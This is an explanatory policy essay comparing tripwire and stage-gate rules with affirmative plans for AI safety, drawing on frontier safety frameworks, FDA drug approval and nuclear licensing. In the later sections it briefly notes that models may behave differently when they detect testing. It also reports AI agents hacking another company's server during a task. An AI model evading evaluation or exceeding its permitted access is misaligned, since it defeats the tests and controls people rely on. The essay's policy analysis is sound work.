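# Risk gates and affirmative plans for safe superintelligence

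## What a gate is and what a plan is

A policy for a dangerous technology can take two broad forms, a gate or a plan, and many policies combine them. A gate sets a condition and stops or restricts work when the condition fails. Drug and nuclear regulators have used gates for decades, and several AI companies have used them since 2023. A plan describes a situation worth reaching, a way to get there, and who has to do what. People concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, have proposed both.

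A gate is any rule that lets an activity continue only if a stated condition holds. An affirmative plan describes an acceptable end state, a route to it, and who must do what along the way. The end state is the lasting situation the plan aims for, described well enough for people to tell whether they have reached it.

### The parts of a gate

Suppose a town closes its beach whenever the bacteria in the water exceed a limit. The rule has five parts. The danger sign is a count above the limit. The test is a laboratory count of the bacteria in samples taken at set places on set days. The response is to keep swimmers out. The release condition is what the town must show before the beach reopens, say two clean samples in a row. The fifth part is a person with the authority to decide, perhaps a health officer, who may have to rule that the water is dirty against the wishes of hotel owners.

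A rule can lack some of these parts and still pass for a gate. A limit has no effect if nobody tests for it, and a closure with no release condition lasts until people tire of it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. These companies' proposals include a response but don't specify the danger sign that would trigger it, the release condition that would end it, or who would decide.

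A tripwire is a gate that is open by default and closes when a specified danger sign appears. For example, a beach stays open until officials close it because a water sample shows contamination. A stage gate is closed by default and opens when someone has supplied specified evidence at the end of a stage. A driving licence works this way, since nobody may drive alone until an examiner has seen enough to pass them.

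The default determines who bears the burden of proof. Under a tripwire, whoever wants to halt the work has to find the danger sign, and the work goes on if nobody looks or the test result is unclear. Under a stage gate, whoever wants to proceed has to produce the evidence, and the work waits until they do. Poor tests therefore let hazards through a tripwire but hold up harmless projects at a stage gate. The distinction is less sharp once a tripwire has halted the work, because whoever wants to resume then has to show that the release condition is met. A tripwire policy also works partly like a stage gate from the beginning if it requires a company to show regularly that it has not reached the danger sign.

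The term "stage gate" comes from product development. Robert Cooper, a researcher on product innovation, first used it in print in 1988, and it later spread through industry. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* divides work on a new product into five stages (concept, business case, development, testing, launch) and puts a gate before each. The project team brings deliverables agreed on beforehand. A fixed group of senior managers, the gatekeepers, judges whether the project is ready for the next stage and worth the money, then gives one of four verdicts. Go sends the project into the next stage. Kill ends it at once. Hold, according to Toolshero's *Stage Gate Process by Robert Cooper explained*, is for a project that is too weak to develop now but not bad enough to shut down, and the firm may take it up again later. Recycle sends the team back to redo part of its work and return to the same gate.

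In Cooper's model, the gatekeepers control the people and money that the next stage needs, so a team they refuse cannot continue. A Go must come with a budget, staff, a timeline and a date for the next gate, a rule that Cooper adopted to prevent "approval without resources". Spending rises from stage to stage as information improves, which he compares to poker players betting more as they see more of the cards.

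Cooper reports, citing a benchmarking study, that 88% of American product-developing firms use the model. He also holds the trademark on the name in Canada and Europe, which is a reason to treat that figure with caution. The comparison with safety policy is limited too. His gatekeepers ask whether a product is a good investment, and their own firm bears most of the loss if they are wrong. When a company misjudges a dangerous technology, much of the loss falls on people who had no say in the decision.

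### The parts of a plan

Unlike a bare tripwire, Cooper's process includes part of a plan. Its stages run in order from idea to launch, so a team that passes one gate knows what it will do next.

The town's closure rule protects swimmers but does nothing about the sewage. A plan for the bay would also have five parts. The end state might be water that stays under the limit all summer without closures. The route might be a new treatment works, followed by a longer outfall pipe. The actors and resources might be the water company to do the building, the council's money to pay for it, and a regulator to issue the permits. Intermediate checks would compare the readings after the treatment works opens with the engineers' predictions. The last part is what to do if a step fails, for example if the readings don't fall or the money runs out halfway.

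An intermediate check can itself be a gate if work stops when the readings are poor, and the town should keep its closure rule while the pipe is being built. But people can reject a plan on many more grounds than a gate. To defend the closure rule, the town only has to show that a high count means danger. To defend the plan, it has to show that the route leads to the end state, that the end state is worth the cost, and that the water company, the council and the regulator will each do their part.

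### Frontier safety frameworks

The gates that AI companies have adopted are mostly tripwires, set out in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie safeguards to the measured capabilities of a developer's AI models. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, finds two components in such policies. The company fixes in advance the conditions under which it could be too dangerous to continue without further safety measures, and it commits to adding those measures or, if they seem insufficient, to stalling. The conditions are usually capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. Capability is a proxy for risk, which is much harder to measure.

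Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and explained it in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. He calls the rule an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. His worked example is about advice on weapons.

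It starts from the threat that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon capable of mass casualties, and very few of those would want to, but the model would extend that knowledge to anyone with access to it. Karnofsky's danger sign, which he calls a tripwire capability, is therefore that the model can advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes he suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10%, and that the person might have a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in the field.

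Ideally, researchers would test the model by giving it to a group of such people, giving a second group everything except the model, and comparing how many succeeded, but success would mean a real weapon. They can approximate the experiment with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, see at which steps the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quicker automated tests. In 2024 most testers did something simpler and asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these questions is far easier than helping someone make a weapon, so a model that fails is probably far from the danger sign, but passing doesn't show that a model is close. Testers must also try to get the model's best performance, since a different prompt, further training or extra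 tools might bring out an ability they missed. Karnofsky therefore allows for a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest the capability is near.

The response restricts both deployment and storage. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Storage matters because anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, however well they work in the public product. To check the deployment safeguards, a red team, a group whose job is to attack them, tries to extract the advice and certifies the safeguards only if the attempt fails. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which in practice means pausing development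 once warning signs appear and resuming when the safeguards are ready.

The primer covers authority in less detail. Karnofsky notes that two companies' policies involve the board or the wider company in key decisions and mention outside audits. He expects the approach to depend on qualified auditors and regulation in the long run.

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and researchers both praised and criticized it. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to write one. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", assess whether its models have breached them, and explain how it will keep risks below them. Each company also agreed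 to publish all this before the next summit, in France. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate".

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 version) compares the twelve policies then published and identifies nine common elements.

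| Element | What the company undertakes | Policies containing it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Keep unauthorised people from getting the weights | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Prevent users from misusing dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Stop release plans if the abilities arrive before the safeguards | 9 |
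| Conditions for halting development | Stop building under the same circumstances | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Test in ways that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | State when and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Set up internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | Revise the policy periodically | 12 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, oversight and periodic revision. Fewer commit to a danger sign, a test and a halt, all of which a gate needs. According to METR's lists, only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) state conditions for halting both deployment and development, and Cohere states neither. The counts record whether a policy addresses a subject, so a weak clause counts as much as a firm one. They also go out of date quickly. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but its *Published company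 policies* now lists version 3.4.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34%, the worst 8% and the median 18%. Those are demanding standards for a practice two years old, and the scores cover only what companies have put in writing. But most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

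At least twelve companies had a framework at the end of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the same figure and adds that the number more than doubled during that year. METR counts twenty companies that promised a framework by signing the Seoul commitments, including four that joined later. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung have published documents, but METR does not count them among the twelve. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

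Some of these promises are now backed by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must submit a framework to the EU's AI Office.

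### The case for gates

People can agree to an if-then commitment without settling whether or when AI will become catastrophically dangerous. Those who expect the danger soon can expect strong safeguards soon, and those who expect it late or never can expect little more than some testing. Painter, METR's policy director, argues in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that sceptics have no reason to object, because if they are right the policy never requires anything of them. He also reports that managers at companies without a framework tend to see safety and security teams as a worthy sideline to building models. Once a company's next model is subject to a threshold, the same managers can see that missing safeguards might delay it, and they hire accordingly. Painter is describing what he has seen as a participant who has advised many of these companies,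 and his account fits what Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying about its own hiring.

The bargain still places some burden on sceptics. Painter mentions a startup of about thirty people that might have to stop all its research to put the required security in place. People who agree on the rule may also disagree about whether a model has triggered it. One criticism Pistillo collects is that observers could reasonably differ over what OpenAI's framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Such a dispute revives the old disagreement about how dangerous AI is, and the release of a finished product now depends on the outcome.

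That makes the burden of proof important. At first it was easy to meet, because companies could show that a model was safe by showing that it failed at dangerous tasks. Painter warned in early 2025 that this was becoming difficult. METR had collected AI research tasks that take human specialists eight hours, and the models did roughly as well as the humans did in their first two hours. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute described AI systems as having "increasingly saturated" the tests of their abilities. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, anticipated this problem and proposed limit evals, the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice within a year or so. If a model does well on those, the developer has no practical way to show that it lacks the dangerous ability and should act as though it may well have it. Pistillo would go further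 and have companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

Competition is a harder problem, because a company that stops while a less careful rival continues may leave the world no safer. Early proposals therefore included an escape clause, under which a developer may carry on if it judges that stopping would make matters worse. In Painter's account, the developer must notify the authorities, press for state intervention, and tell its staff and the public openly that the risk has arrived. The clause does not specify who verifies the developer's judgement or what the state should do when notified. These gaps have become pressing because, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally by mid-2026, some of them citing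 competitors.

Suppose the thresholds were clear, the tests were sound, nobody could overrule the decision-maker, and every competitor were bound by the same rule. A developer would stop at each threshold, build the safeguards, and continue to the next. Karnofsky and Painter both value the roadmap this produces, and it is a real benefit. But the roadmap is only a schedule of safeguards, each due by the time some ability arrives. A company could follow it all the way to superintelligence without anyone having decided whether to build superintelligence, who should control it, or what the world should look like afterwards.

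The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that companies have put more work into their gates than into their plans. Its reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, a C+ and a C for their safety frameworks. For existential safety, a category that includes the company's strategy for preventing catastrophe from highly advanced AI, the same three got D+, D+ and D, and the other six companies failed. The grades are the judgements of seven reviewers, and the existential safety category is an imperfect measure of planning because it also covers monitoring and research. A gate settles when to stop, which leaves open what settles where to go and whether people who disagree about the danger can agree on that too.

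## Drug development: trials that stop most candidates

The US introduced its gates for new drugs in response to disasters. In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, describes the laws that followed. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but gave the agency only 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the US, Congress also required companies to show in clinical trials that a drug works. The FDA must now explicitly approve a new drug before anyone may sell it.

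### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Before a company can give people a new compound that might treat arthritis, it must send the FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* rules. The company reports its animal toxicity tests, its manufacturing method and the protocol for each planned trial, and explains why it considers the trials reasonably safe. An institutional review board, or ethics committee, must also approve each trial. The company may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. This is a stage gate because the company must supply the evidence, but trials can start without the FDA's explicit approval, so part of the burden falls on the agency's reviewers to find any problems within those 30 days.

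Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 healthy volunteers or patients. Researchers raise the dose and watch for side effects, measure how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug, and look for early signs that it works. The results must be good enough for them to design Phase 2, which includes no more than several hundred people with the disease. Some usually receive a placebo or an existing treatment, so that researchers can tell whether the drug treats the disease and identify its common short-term side effects. If it seems to work, researchers test it in Phase 3 on several hundred to several thousand people, enough to weigh its benefits against its risks and write instructions for doctors.

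Once an IND is in effect, a company may start a new trial as soon as it has sent the FDA the protocol and the ethics committee has approved it, so the FDA doesn't formally approve each move to the next phase. The agency can intervene, but in practice the company often stops development itself, because the results are disappointing or because, as in Cooper's model, the product no longer looks worth the money.

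The FDA alone decides whether a drug passes the next gate. The company submits a marketing application with its full record of laboratory, animal and human studies, and a review team takes six to ten months to decide. The company must show that the drug is safe for its stated use and provide "substantial evidence" that it works, which usually means two well-controlled trials. If the FDA approves the drug, the number of people exposed to it can rise from a few thousand to millions.

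A trial of a few thousand people will miss many rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one person in 10,000, trials in which 3,000 people take it have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one such injury. A million users would suffer about a hundred such injuries. After approval the FDA therefore collects reports of suspected side effects from companies, doctors and patients, and it can order further studies, change the label or seek to withdraw the drug. Regulation at this stage works as a tripwire instead of a stage gate, and the drug stays on sale until someone finds a reason to remove it.

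### The clinical hold

The FDA also has a tripwire during the trials, the clinical hold, which has all five parts of a gate. Under section 312.42 of the regulations, a clinical hold is an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one in progress.

The main ground for an FDA hold is that a trial exposes, or would expose, people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". The FDA may also impose a hold if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure that informs them about the drug is misleading, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risk. This last ground lets the agency stop work when the evidence is unclear, whereas many tripwires let it continue. In Phases 2 and 3, the agency may also stop a trial whose design clearly can't answer its intended question.

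The test depends on the company to report problems. The company has 15 days to tell the FDA about a suspected reaction that is both serious and unexpected, and seven days if it was fatal or life-threatening. The company must first decide that the drug may have caused the event, so the FDA often depends on the judgement of someone who would like the trial to continue.

Under a full clinical hold, nobody new may receive the drug, and people already taking it should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. FDA guidance also allows a partial hold, which restricts only part of the work.

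The conditions for lifting a hold are also written down. The agency identifies the problems in its order, and the company has to send a complete written response to them. The 1997 Modernization Act requires FDA staff to answer in writing within 30 days. If they miss that deadline, the trial stays closed until the agency lifts the hold, whereas a new trial can start after 30 days without a response. The director of the FDA division responsible for the drug normally has authority over the hold, and the company can ask the agency to reconsider. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* records that when the agency codified the procedure in 1987, some commenters welcomed it and a number objected to the criteria. The phrase "unreasonable and significant" still leaves room for argument, but one named official decides, and the company knows which problems it must address.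 If the FDA goes further and terminates the IND, the company has to end every trial under it and recall the drug.

### How many candidates get through

BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, compiled the standard figures on success in its *New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report*, with Informa Pharma Intelligence and QLS Advisors. A programme here means one drug for one disease, so a drug tried against arthritis and psoriasis counts twice. The right-hand column of the table applies the report's rates to 1,000 programmes that enter Phase 1.

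| Step | Share that succeed, 2011 to 2020 | Programmes left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 52% | 520 |
| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 29% | 151 |
| Phase 3 to marketing application | 58% | 87 |
| Application to approval | 91% | 80 |

Multiplying the four rates gives about 0.08 (0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91), so roughly one programme in twelve reaches the market. Phase 2, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, stops the largest share of the programmes that enter it.

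Other researchers get different totals, mostly because they count differently. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, analysed about 406,000 entries of trial data on more than 21,000 compounds and put the overall success rate at 13.8%. Multiplying the success rates of the separate phases in the same data gave them 6.9%. The gap comes from missing records. If a database has entries for a drug in Phase 1 and Phase 3 but not Phase 2, the multiplication method misses a success. To get the 13.8% figure, Wong and colleagues traced each drug's whole path and assumed that such a drug had passed Phase 2. That is reasonable for most drugs, although a few skip the phase.

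Their overall figure of 13.8% also depends on how they treat unfinished programmes. The rates they give for the three steps to approval (66.4%, 58.3% and 59.0%) multiply to about 23%. The overall calculation leaves out every programme still in progress, including many that had already passed Phase 1, so early failures make up a larger share of the programmes counted.

The most recent industry figures are lower. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts the rate for 2014 to 2023 at 6.7%, based on 10,954 programmes, down from 7.9% three years earlier. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) criticises the method of multiplying the success rates of each phase. It counts the compounds that large companies took into Phase 1 between 2006 and 2022 and the first approvals that resulted, and finds an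 average success rate of about 14%, with individual companies ranging from 8% to 23%. These companies are among the best resourced in the industry, so their average is probably higher than that of the industry as a whole. Together, these estimates suggest that roughly 7% to 14% of candidates succeed.

Drug development works even though nine in ten candidates fail, because most of them fail early. In the table, 849 of the 1,000 programmes end before a Phase 3 trial. Most of these have cost the company far less than a full programme and have exposed tens or hundreds of people instead of thousands. Revenue from approved drugs covers the failures, and patients can wait for another candidate because thousands are in development.

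However, the failure rate doesn't show that the gates are well placed. Weak candidates would fail at any sensible gate, and companies also drop drugs that might have helped people. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without noticeably improving their quality. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. The loss Peltzman described is hard to see because deaths aren't attributed to the lack of a drug that never reached the market.

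### How a danger gets past several gates

The opposite error is letting a dangerous product through, and the chance of this can add up over a series of gates. As an invented example, suppose a project passes through five gates. At each gate there is a 10% chance that the project has acquired a new hidden danger, and the test there detects 80% of such dangers. The chance that a danger gets past any one gate is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. The chance that none gets past any of the five is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so at least one gets through about 9.6% of the time.

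Adding stages increases the overall risk if each stage brings a new danger. If instead one danger is present from the start and five independent tests each have a 20% chance of missing it, it escapes all five with probability 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. Drug trials more closely resemble this second case, since the molecule stays the same and each phase tests it again in a larger group. But the tests may all miss a danger for the same reason, and a drug may become dangerous only under conditions that the early trials didn't include.

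Tests in monkeys did not reveal the danger of TGN1412, an antibody first given to people in London in March 2006. The German company TeGenero had designed it to stimulate T cells, a type of immune cell, and hoped to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. After the British regulator approved the trial, six healthy men received a dose 500 times smaller, relative to body weight, than one that had appeared safe in monkeys, and two more received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that all six men given the drug had a violent immune reaction within 90 minutes. Their lungs and kidneys began to fail within a day. All six survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

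Researchers later found that a type of T cell that reacted strongly in the volunteers lacks the antibody's target in the monkey species TeGenero had used, so more monkeys or a longer monkey study would not have revealed the danger. The trial's design added to the harm because staff gave the men the drug about ten minutes apart, before the first could show symptoms. If they had waited a day after the first man's dose, one man would probably have fallen ill instead of six.

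A British expert group recommended staggering the doses in such trials and basing the starting dose on the smallest amount expected to have any effect, as well as on animal toxicity. European regulators added similar advice to their guidance in 2007. The failure was serious, but it injured only six people, and regulators and companies could learn from it before anyone else took the drug.

Vioxx proved dangerous under conditions that the trials before approval hadn't covered well. The FDA approved the painkiller (rofecoxib) in 1999, and it became a popular arthritis treatment. In 2000 a large trial found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, the manufacturer, attributed the difference to a protective effect of naproxen. The FDA added a warning to the label in 2002, and the drug stayed on sale.

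The clearest evidence came from a Merck trial designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that, among about 2,600 patients, those on Vioxx had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients per year, against 0.78 for those on a placebo. The difference appeared only after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, by which time some 80 million people had taken it. Graham and colleagues (2005, *The Lancet*) estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the US. That estimate extrapolates from one health insurer's patients and is uncertain, but even a fraction of it would far exceed the harm that any Phase 1 trial has done.

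### Where drug developers write plans

A gate can only reject compounds that someone has proposed. The FDA doesn't decide which diseases deserve a drug, and companies tend to choose those with enough paying patients. So in 1983 Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act, which offers tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales for drugs that treat rare diseases.

The gates don't supply a biological theory either. A trial can show that a drug for Alzheimer's disease fails without showing what causes the disease. Better theory seems to help candidates pass. Wong and colleagues found that programmes that selected patients by a biomarker (a measurable sign such as a genetic mutation) succeeded 10.3% of the time, against 5.5% for the others. Most of these trials were in cancer, and companies may use biomarkers where they already understand the disease best, so the comparison doesn't prove that selecting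 patients this way caused the difference.

Companies set the goal themselves, and many write it down early. In 2007 the FDA published draft guidance on the target product profile, a document that lists the claims a company hopes to print on the drug's label and the studies that would support each one. For the arthritis drug, the profile might specify a daily pill for adults that reduces joint pain more than an existing treatment, with no increase in serious infections. Companies often set a minimum result as well as the one they hope for, so they know when to abandon the programme.

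The company works backwards from the profile to a development plan and discusses it with the regulator. They meet at the end of Phase 2 to review whether Phase 3 is safe and whether its trials could support approval. A company may also ask for a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA agrees in writing to the design of a major trial. The agency can withdraw that agreement only in limited circumstances, such as a substantial scientific problem found after the trial has begun.

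These documents contain most of the parts of an affirmative plan. The label describes the end state, and the trials are the route to it, which the company must pay for and carry out. The regulations also call for companies to build contingencies into Phase 2 and 3 protocols at the outset, such as a plan to switch nonresponding patients to another therapy. But the end state is only one drug, approved for one use in an existing market and health system, and people who object to the drug can go without it.

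Accelerated approval is where a gate depends most on a plan. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate, a result such as a smaller tumour that is reasonably likely to predict longer or better life. In return, the company usually has to run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit. The rule got HIV and cancer drugs to patients years earlier. It also let companies sell a drug before finishing the confirmatory trial, which weakened their incentive to finish it quickly.

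In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department examined 104 approvals whose confirmatory trials were incomplete. For 35 of them, at least one trial had missed its planned completion date. Public insurers spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with late trials. Patients and insurers are paying for a benefit that nobody has confirmed, though the drugs may still work.

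The FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial reported in 2019 that the drug did not improve the health of newborns or reduce premature births. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested it, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023, about four years after the trial results. By then Congress had given the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawal and the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. With that power, the FDA can make companies do part of the promised work before approval, when they still have something to gain by doing it.

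### Proposals to approve AI models like drugs

Several people have proposed the same kind of gate for AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create the field, argued on a podcast in October 2026 that companies should have to convince a federal regulator before releasing a model. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as saying that the FDA process, which he estimated at about $1 billion of work for a drug, "seems like the very least we should have for AI". The next month, in a *Guardian* interview reported in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he asked for "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm. He compared the current practice of releasing products and facing lawsuits later to the handling of thalidomide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for compliance like that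 required of drug and aircraft makers.

Official proposals have been weaker. In May 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a working group to develop ways for government officials to examine new models before release, without necessarily being able to block them. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and contrasted it with the clinical trials that the FDA requires of drug companies. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack and report serious incidents, but it doesn't make them wait for a regulator's approval.

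*Certified Safe* sets out a fuller scheme, modelled mainly on the certification of aircraft. A company planning to train a model above some threshold of computing power would first need a training authorisation. To get one, it would estimate the model's abilities and agree to safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the company would design an experiment to meet each one. After training, the company would run the experiments. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a card stating how the company may deploy the model and what it must monitor afterwards.

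The proposal lists several difficulties. Companies might use a model internally without permission, regulators might fail to identify every safety requirement, and reliable experiments do not yet exist for all of the requirements. The threshold might also cover the wrong models, and the process might slow American companies down. The most serious difficulty is designing the requirements and experiments, because without them a regulator would have no good grounds for approving or blocking a model.

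In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a combination of minimum experiments and a government licence that depends on them. They doubt that a simple version would suit advanced AI. A regulator would struggle to define the product, because the FDA approves a particular molecule, at stated doses, for a stated use, whereas a developer or customer can change an AI model by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. The possible harms are also hard to list, let alone assign probabilities to, and they could spread to people who never used the product. Several companies may build, adapt and deploy the same system, so it is unclear who should apply for approval.

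Carpenter and Ezell still see a future for the idea because they think governments can learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better testing. The FDA's history supports them, since it took 24 years and the thalidomide disaster to get from the 1938 law to the 1962 one. They and the people who want a licence now disagree mainly about whether there is time to learn that slowly about AI.

### What drug gates depend on

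Drug trials can stop most candidates because there are so many. Only a handful of developers build advanced AI, and by 2024 a leading model cost more than $100 million to train. Successive models also share methods and data, so a flaw that stops one is likely to appear in the next. A regulator that approved 8% of them would bring the field close to a standstill. But a developer can retrain a model that fails, while a chemist has to replace a toxic molecule with a different one. Retraining would make a refusal less of a setback, but it would also tempt developers to train a model until it passes the test while the underlying fault remains.

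The gates also depend on limiting early exposure. A Phase 1 trial puts 20 to 80 volunteers at risk. AI developers can also limit access to a new model, but the tests themselves may affect outsiders. In the summer of 2026, according to Financial Express' *'Same as pharma'*, AI agents working on a task for OpenAI hacked into a server belonging to another company, Hugging Face. A dangerous model can also escape the trial if someone steals its weights, so *Certified Safe* proposes that approval start before training. Stronger isolation and security could limit early exposure, but a regulator would have to verify both before the first test.

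The third condition is that tests predict what will happen in use. Drug trials predict imperfectly, as TGN1412 and Vioxx showed, but each phase tests the drug in humans, the results come with error rates, and patients later take the same molecule that was tested. An AI model may behave differently when it can tell from its inputs that it is being tested, and its users may later give it tasks that no tester tried. Statistical evidence of the kind Hinton wants is easiest to obtain for frequent, moderate harms such as bad medical advice and hardest to obtain for a rare catastrophe, because a thousand harmless trials do little to rule out an event that would be disastrous even if it happened only once.

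Finally, stopping has to be safe. When the FDA halts an arthritis trial, most patients return to their existing treatment, and those who would be harmed by stopping can stay on the drug. Rival companies can't gain by skipping the trials, because they need the same approval to sell in the American market. This applies even to foreign companies outside the FDA's authority. But an AI developer that trains a model abroad, or only for its own use, doesn't need access to American customers, so requiring a licence to sell the model would not stop it.

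## Nuclear reactors: licences granted in stages

Nuclear regulators have to judge a plant largely from its design, because the owner spends nearly all the money before the reactor first runs, and at full power the plant puts everyone living nearby at some risk. A drug company, by contrast, can start with twenty volunteers and spend most of its money later, once the results look good. Nuclear regulators have repeatedly changed how much of their judgement comes before construction starts.

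In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether to license a reactor. It began work in 1975, after Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it.

### Building before every question has an answer

Every American power reactor running before 2023 received a construction permit and then an operating licence under Part 50 of the federal energy regulations. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes how this works. The company first submits a safety analysis report containing the design, site data, and an account of hypothetical accidents and the equipment that would prevent or limit them. NRC staff review the surrounding population, the geology and weather, the plant's expected response to accidents, the company's competence and its emergency plans. The Advisory Committee on Reactor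 Safeguards, a group of independent experts, does its own review. A board of one lawyer and two technical specialists then holds a public hearing, which local people can petition to join as parties.

If the company gets its permit, it builds the plant and submits a final safety analysis report describing the finished design and the operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the committee review the plant again. This time a hearing takes place only if someone whose interests are at stake asks for one.

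Under section 50.35 of the regulations, a company can get a construction permit before resolving technical details that can reasonably wait, provided the NRC has reasonable assurance that the company will resolve them by the time the plant is finished. Trade unions challenged this approach over a reactor near Detroit, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company has invested millions, the momentum is on its side, and that no agency "wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant'".

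### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced a nuclear plant in 1965 and expected it to cost about $70 million. It chose a site at Shoreham, on the island's north shore, and received a construction permit in 1973. At that time a company didn't need an approved plan for evacuating the surrounding area.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 changed that. In 1980 the NRC began to require emergency plans for everyone within about ten miles of a plant, and expected state and local governments to help write and carry them out. Long Island is hard to evacuate because people living east of Shoreham would have to drive west past the plant to reach the mainland. In February 1983 the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that no plan could work and refused to take part in one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

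LILCO wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and drive buses. A New York court ruled in 1985 that a private company had no authority to use such police powers. The company also had engineering problems, including a broken crankshaft in an emergency diesel generator in 1983, but it could fix those itself.

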